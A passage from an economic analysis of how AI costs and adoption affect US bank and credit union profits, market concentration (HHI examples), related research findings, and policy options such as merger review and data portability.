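AI would be a small part of what a typical merger saves. Suppose two credit unions like the one in the earlier budget merge, each with $300 million in assets, $9 million in overhead and $185,000 in AI costs. If overhead falls by the 2% to 4% that Kovner and colleagues' estimates imply for a doubling in size, the merger saves roughly $400,000 to $770,000 a year. If AI costs other than model fees grow by 60% when an institution doubles in size, as compliance costs did in the 2014 survey, the combined AI bill falls from $370,000 to $304,000, saving $66,000 a year. Moving one credit union to the other's core system could cost $1 million, which the AI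 saving alone would take about 15 years to cover. Two credit unions that wanted only to share AI costs would do better to share a supplier than to merge.

### Why higher costs have not meant much lower profits

Banks with $100 million to $1 billion in assets earned $1.43 before tax per $100 of assets in 2025, almost as much as the $1.48 earned by the largest banks. For each $100 of assets, the smaller banks spent 99 cents more on operations and took in 22 cents less from fees and other noninterest income. But they earned about 93 cents more in net interest (interest received minus interest paid) and set aside 24 cents less for bad loans.

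After tax, small banks' profits were slightly higher, at $1.23 compared with $1.17. This overstates their lead, because many small banks are S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on profits through their personal returns. As a share of shareholders' equity, the two groups' profits were close, at 11.6% and 12.0%.

Only the smallest banks are clearly behind. Those with less than $100 million in assets earned a 7.3% return on equity, and 13.3% of them lost money in 2025. By comparison, 4.1% of banks with $100 million to $1 billion in assets lost money, and none of the largest banks did. The FDIC counted 3,909 community banks at the end of 2025, and their combined profit rose 22.5% that year.

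Small banks have therefore survived a cost disadvantage of about one percentage point of assets, many times the 6.2 basis points in the illustrative AI budget. A fixed cost as small as that budget is unlikely to decide whether a $300 million bank stays independent. AI would do more damage if it reduced the interest income that makes up for small banks' high operating costs.

That could happen on either side of the balance sheet. Banks with $100 million to $1 billion in assets paid 1.91% for the money they lent and invested in 2025, while the largest banks paid 2.29%, partly because local depositors do not shop around. If AI assistants moved people's savings to the best available rate and small banks had to pay what the largest banks pay, small banks' pretax return would fall from 1.43% of assets to about 1.07%. If national banks used AI to judge small businesses and local banks had to cut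 their loan rates by a quarter of a percentage point, local banks would lose income equal to about 0.17% of assets. Neither has visibly happened, since the net interest margin at community banks widened by 0.31 percentage points in 2025.

Credit unions have thinner profits than banks, partly because they return money to members through better rates. According to NCUA, credit unions as a whole earned an annualized 0.83% of assets in early 2026, and the median credit union earned 0.66%. The gap between the two was 38 basis points in 2022, two in 2024 and seven in 2025, so it does not show a steadily growing advantage for large credit unions since AI arrived. About 15% of credit unions were losing money in the first quarter of 2026.

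Profit also limits a credit union's growth, because it is the main source of net worth. At the system's average net worth ratio of 11.24%, a return of 0.66% supports asset growth of about 5.9% a year without lowering the ratio. An AI budget of 6.2 basis points that brought no savings would cut that growth to 5.3%. Only credit unions well above the 7% regulatory line could grow faster for a while by letting their ratio fall.

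## What AI adoption does to market concentration

AI makes a banking market more concentrated only if large banks use it to win customers from smaller banks or to buy those banks. A bank with lower costs wins customers only if it offers better rates or service, customers switch, and rivals can't match the offer. In banking, any of these conditions can fail.

### From lower costs to a larger market share

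In the earlier example, a $1 trillion bank with its own layer of AI saved 7.8 basis points more, as a share of assets, than a $300 million bank that only rented AI. If the larger bank spent the whole difference on raising savings rates, a customer with $20,000 would gain about $16 a year. Few people would move their salary deposit and a dozen automatic payments to another bank for $16. A company with a $2 million loan would save $1,560 a year from an equal cut in loan rates, but it might have to leave a banker who knows its business.

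A bank whose customers rarely switch has little reason to pass on the money it saves with AI, and may keep it as profit. Better service may attract more customers than slightly better rates would, as happened with mobile apps.

Deposit insurance also slows switching. The government insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank or credit union, so most households would lose nothing if a small bank fell behind on AI and failed. Businesses often hold more than that and may prefer a bank they expect the government to rescue. Small banks are therefore more likely to lose business accounts than household savings.

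Small institutions can also respond by matching a 7.8 basis point improvement. This would cost a $300 million bank with average 2025 earnings for its size about 5% of its pretax profit, and the median credit union about 12% of its profit. A credit union has no outside shareholders to object, and it already passes much of its surplus to members through better rates, so members may see little reason to leave. But the lower profit would slow the credit union's growth.

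### Why fewer banks need not mean more concentration

Suppose four local banks hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a town's deposits, which gives an HHI of 3,000. The table shows what could happen to the smallest bank.

| What happens to the bank with 10% | Town's HHI | Change in number of US banks |
|---|---|---|
| It stays independent | 3,000 | None |
| A bank from outside the town buys it | 3,000 | One fewer |
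| It merges with the bank that has 20% | 3,400 | One fewer |
| It closes, and its customers spread across the others in proportion to their size | 3,580 | One fewer |
| The bank with 40% buys it | 3,800 | One fewer |

Four of the five cases reduce the national number of banks by one, but the increase in the town's concentration index ranges from zero to 800 points. A merger adds twice the product of the two banks' market shares to the index, so a purchase by the largest local bank raises it most. When an outside bank buys the smallest one, customers have as many banks to choose from as before, although staff at a distant head office may now decide who gets a loan.

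A town's banking market can become less concentrated while the country's becomes more concentrated. If a national bank enters the town and takes 10 percentage points of market share from the largest local bank, the national bank grows, but the town's index falls to 2,400 because five banks now hold 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10% of the market.

### Local and national concentration today

Nationally, the four largest banks hold 39% of bank assets and the ten largest hold 52%, according to dd4all's *US Banking Concentration*. The page is anonymous and undated, but its total of 4,408 banks matches the FDIC's counts for 2025. The asset shares imply a national HHI of roughly 500, far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Deposit shares will differ somewhat from asset shares.

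The largest banks can do little to raise their share of deposits by buying other banks. Federal law generally bars a bank from an interstate merger that would give it more than 10% of the country's deposits, with an exception for failing banks. JPMorgan Chase is over that limit, so AI would increase its share mainly by helping it win customers.

Local markets can be much more concentrated than the national market. In Connecticut, Bank of America held 22.96% of deposits in June 2025, Webster Bank held 22.77%, and M&T Bank was third with 11%, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Bank of America, Webster remain in tight race for deposit dominance*. The published shares of the top ten banks put the state's HHI at about 1,300, more than twice the national figure, even though JPMorgan Chase, the country's largest bank, held only 4.9% of the state's deposits.

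A state is too large to be one market for someone who wants a nearby branch. Kutzbach, Wagner and Watson (2026), in *Bank Competition for Neighborhood Deposits*, note that researchers disagree about whether to measure competition by county, metropolitan area, zip code or something else. Merger reviews use broad areas, which average over customers who may have very different banks to choose from.

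Official deposit figures also leave out some competitors. The FDIC publishes deposits for more than 76,000 bank offices, but only for institutions it insures, which excludes nearly all credit unions. If the town with four banks also had a credit union with a quarter as much in deposits as the four banks combined, its true index would be 2,320 instead of 3,000. Online accounts cause a different error, because a bank may record them at an office far from where the customer lives.

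ICBA's *Community Bank Coverage Analysis* (2025) counts 1,241 counties without a branch of a large bank and 967 without a credit union branch, but only 79 without a community bank. ICBA has an interest in showing how widely community banks operate. In those 1,241 counties, a large bank can compete only by phone and online unless it opens a branch or buys a local bank. AI could make remote service good enough to attract customers there, which would at first add a competitor to places that have few.

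### Evidence from other industries, 2010 to 2018

No study has measured how AI changes concentration among banks, but several have measured it across industries. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists US public companies employed, then compared growth in the share of AI workers from 2010 to 2018 with growth in sales. If a company's AI share grew by one standard deviation more than another's, a typical gap between companies, its sales grew about 19.5% more over the eight years.

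The link between AI and growth was much stronger among companies that were already large. Industries that hired more AI workers also became more concentrated. A one-standard-deviation increase in an industry's share of AI workers was associated with an increase of 120 to 180 points in its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, and an increase of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in its largest firm's market share.

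Fast-growing companies might simply have had more money to hire AI specialists, so Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had hired before 2010 from universities strong in AI research. These companies could later recruit AI graduates more easily, for reasons that had little to do with their own growth prospects. They grew faster, which supports a causal effect of AI investment on the growth of individual companies. The researchers do not claim a causal effect on concentration, because industries that invested in AI may have differed in other ways.

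The companies grew by creating new products, as their patents and trademarks show, rather than by cutting costs. Their operating costs rose about as fast as their sales, and sales per worker did not change. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens when a bank uses AI to offer a kind of loan it could not judge before than when it uses AI to process loans more cheaply.

### Cloud computing and AI in China

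*The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) compares AI with cloud computing. In 2013 Amazon, Microsoft and IBM entered the Chinese cloud market after the government relaxed its restrictions, and the price of computing over the internet fell sharply. Both technologies use this kind of computing, so the researchers could compare how the price drop affected industries that relied on each.

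They estimated each industry's exposure to the cloud and AI by searching companies' official business descriptions for words such as "e-commerce" (cloud) and "machine learning" (AI). They then compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2013. The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure.

| Outcome | Cloud computing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new firms | 13% to 25% higher | No clear effect |
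| Risk of closing, smallest third of firms | 18% higher | 1% higher |
| Risk of closing, middle third | 14% higher | 5% lower |
| Risk of closing, largest third | 12% higher | 22% lower |
| HHI based on assets | 22% to 35% lower | 11% to 19% higher |
| HHI based on sales | 19% to 28% lower | 10% to 14% higher |

Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast to costs. Renting cloud computing lets a firm pay for what it uses instead of making a large initial purchase, which helps small firms. AI in those years required specialists and large amounts of data, so it added fixed costs. In a separate sample of listed Chinese companies, those that adopted the cloud came to have fewer fixed assets relative to income, and those that adopted AI came to have more.

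A study of French firms, *Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (2024), also found that cloud services helped smaller firms grow more than larger ones.

The Chinese measure of AI is crude. Its keywords include "automation" and "intelligence", so a factory with robots could count as exposed to AI. In 2014, China also made it much easier to register a company, which may have produced more start-ups in online businesses than in mining, regardless of the price of computing. That could explain some of the apparent effect of the cloud, but it less easily explains the effect of AI on large firms' survival.

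If the cost explanation is right, rented generative AI's effect on concentration should be closer to the cloud's than to earlier AI's. AI for credit scoring depends more on specialists and data, so it is more likely to favor large lenders.

### What changed after 2019

More recent data suggest that the link between AI and concentration has weakened. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison of US industries using job advertisements that asked for AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, industries whose share of these advertisements grew by one standard deviation more had about a 30% larger increase in concentration (HHI). From 2019 to 2025, the difference was 0.6%, which could easily be due to chance. The later estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

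The change may partly reflect the researchers' use of job advertisements to identify which companies use AI. A company that rents AI may never advertise for an AI specialist, so it would look like a non-user. Renting became far more common after 2022, which made job advertisements a worse guide to AI use. This could weaken the measured link even if the real one had not changed. The data on concentration also cover only public companies.

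Firooz and colleagues offer an explanation based on which firms adopt AI. In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can use AI. When AI gets cheaper, large firms that already use it cut their costs and gain market share. Some smaller firms also start using AI because it is now worth the fixed cost, and they win back customers. Concentration rises while few firms use AI, because the gain to large firms is the bigger effect. It starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI, when the spread to smaller firms becomes the bigger effect. The pattern is similar even when firms can improve their AI with their own data, which favors large firms.

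US adoption was about 18% in the winter of 2025–26 and had reached 24.6% by October 2026, so on this model concentration should already be falling. But the model fits small banks poorly. The number of firms using AI can change, but no firm can close or merge, and much of the concern about small banks is that they will disappear. The model also measures concentration by the sales of the top 10% of firms. In US banking that would be more than 400 banks, some with only about $3 billion in assets, so the measure would not change if customers moved from a $5 billion bank to JPMorgan Chase.

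Markups, meaning prices relative to costs, rose faster in industries where AI hiring grew more. One standard deviation more growth in AI hiring was associated with markups about 5% higher in the first period and 4% higher in the second, though the evidence for the first period is weak. This is consistent with companies keeping part of their savings instead of using them to take customers from rivals. However, Babina and colleagues found no change in markups at companies that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018.

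In the model, markups depend on why AI spreads. If AI itself becomes cheaper or better, markups keep rising because adopters' costs fall. If the fixed cost of adoption falls, markups eventually come down as smaller firms catch up. Cheaper data preparation and compliance might therefore do more for bank customers than another cut in the price of AI models.

Few of the largest companies have integrated AI deeply into their business. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to score companies' annual reports and judged that 11% had done so in 2025. Two thirds of those were technology companies. Deep adopters had higher profit margins than non-adopters but no more revenue per employee. The study does not measure market shares, but it suggests that most large companies outside technology do not yet have the deep integration that could widen their lead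 over smaller competitors.

### Who owns banking's AI patents

Patents give some idea of which banks develop AI themselves. In a Federal Reserve study, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation by Financial Innovators*, Timmerman (2025) counted AI patents filed from 2000 to 2020 by organizations that also held finance patents. She measured concentration with an HHI based on each organization's share of the patents instead of its share of sales.

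Banks had the most concentrated patents of the three groups she studied. Her estimates imply a starting concentration index of about 3,900 for banks, compared with 800 for other financial firms and 450 for companies outside finance. The number of AI patents per bank also grew faster than the number per firm in the other groups. Large, diversified banks, rather than regional banks, accounted for that growth.

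The HHI for banks stayed roughly stable over the two decades, but the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose. The two measures can move differently because the Gini coefficient is more sensitive to differences among smaller patent holders. Timmerman concludes that the technological gap between large and small banks may be widening.

Her high HHI for banks partly reflects how few of them hold patents. If five banks held equal numbers of patents, the index would be 2,000, and if 100 companies did, it would be 100. Most community banks have no patents and are not in the data, so the real inequality is greater than her figures show. The study is good evidence that a few banks dominated AI invention before generative AI arrived. It provides little evidence about who will gain deposits, because a bank can use AI it didn't invent, and a patented method may never reach customers.

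### Policy options

Governments could try to limit concentration by reducing small institutions' fixed costs, helping customers switch providers and take their data with them, sharing infrastructure, or controlling mergers.

Lighter rules for small banks lower the fixed cost of being a bank, which leaves more money and staff time for AI. In April 2026 regulators cut the community bank leverage ratio, a simple capital requirement that qualifying small banks can choose, from 9% to 8% of assets, according to Gibson Dunn's *Monthly Bank Regulatory Report (April 2026)* (2026). A bank with $300 million in assets now needs $24 million in capital under this option instead of $27 million. In September regulators also let more community banks go 18 months between examinations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026).

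The main objection to lighter rules for small banks is that their customers need protection too. A faulty credit model does the same harm to a rejected borrower whether the lender has 50 employees or 200,000, and a bank with less capital is more likely to fail. Lighter rules help small banks compete only if large banks do not get similar relief. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) describes proposals to streamline capital requirements for the largest banks as well.

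**Data portability.** If customers can take their records to another lender, a bank gains less from collecting them. Babina and colleagues argue that the benefits of AI depend heavily on who owns the data, and the British open-banking study suggests that portability helps new lenders enter. A similar right to move their data could help banks change AI suppliers. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that users may find it hard to leave an AI service that holds their usage history.

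Large banks can also use portable data, and they are more likely to have software that turns it into a quick offer. If small lenders can't afford such tools, data portability could make them lose their best customers faster.

A public or jointly owned system spreads a fixed cost over many institutions. The Federal Reserve already does this for instant payments with FedNow, which banks and credit unions of any size can join. An equivalent for AI might be a shared pool of fraud records or a laboratory that tests credit models for small lenders. But thousands of institutions would then depend on one system and be exposed to its errors. The system would probably also run on rented cloud computing, a market where three companies take almost two thirds of the revenue, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology.

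The government could also pay firms to adopt AI. In the model by Firooz and colleagues, a subsidy of about 3% of adopters' revenue raises welfare the most, with a gain equivalent to a 0.35% increase in consumption. It also reduces the market share of the top 10% of firms. But a subsidy based on revenue would pay the most to the largest banks, which would have adopted AI anyway.

Regulators can block a merger that would leave customers with too few choices, or approve one that would give small banks enough scale to compete. US policy is moving toward faster approval. In September 2026, the FDIC proposed new timelines for reviewing mergers (Sanneh, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*, 2026). Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee have argued that buyers often bring better management and more products (Orrick, *House Financial Services Committee Republicans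 urge Fed to speed up bank merger*, 2026).

Critics expect the FDIC's bank merger plan to leave fewer local banks and branches. Richardson, Mitchell and Flynn (2026) warn in *Without a Comment Period, FDIC's Rapid Review Track for De Minimis Mergers* that the plan could put hundreds of branches at risk and give rural communities little say. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the plan would turn reviews into a rubber stamp, according to *Watchdog group urges FDIC to scrap bank merger plan* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026). *FDIC's Hill defends supervision and merger reforms* (Berry, 2026) reports that FDIC chair Travis Hill replied to such criticism by saying the changes are meant to make banks safer.

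A strict limit on local concentration can also make a market more concentrated. In the town with four banks, a merger between the two smallest raises the HHI from 3,000 to 3,400, which might lead a regulator to block it. If the merger is blocked and the smallest bank then closes, the index rises to 3,580. CSBS has argued for an exception that would let community banks in the same rural market merge more easily. The exception makes sense if the smaller bank would otherwise close, but regulators would have to judge whether it would, and both banks would have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

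Merger review also doesn't apply when customers switch banks on their own, so regulators couldn't use it to stop a national bank from using AI to win a town's depositors one at a time.
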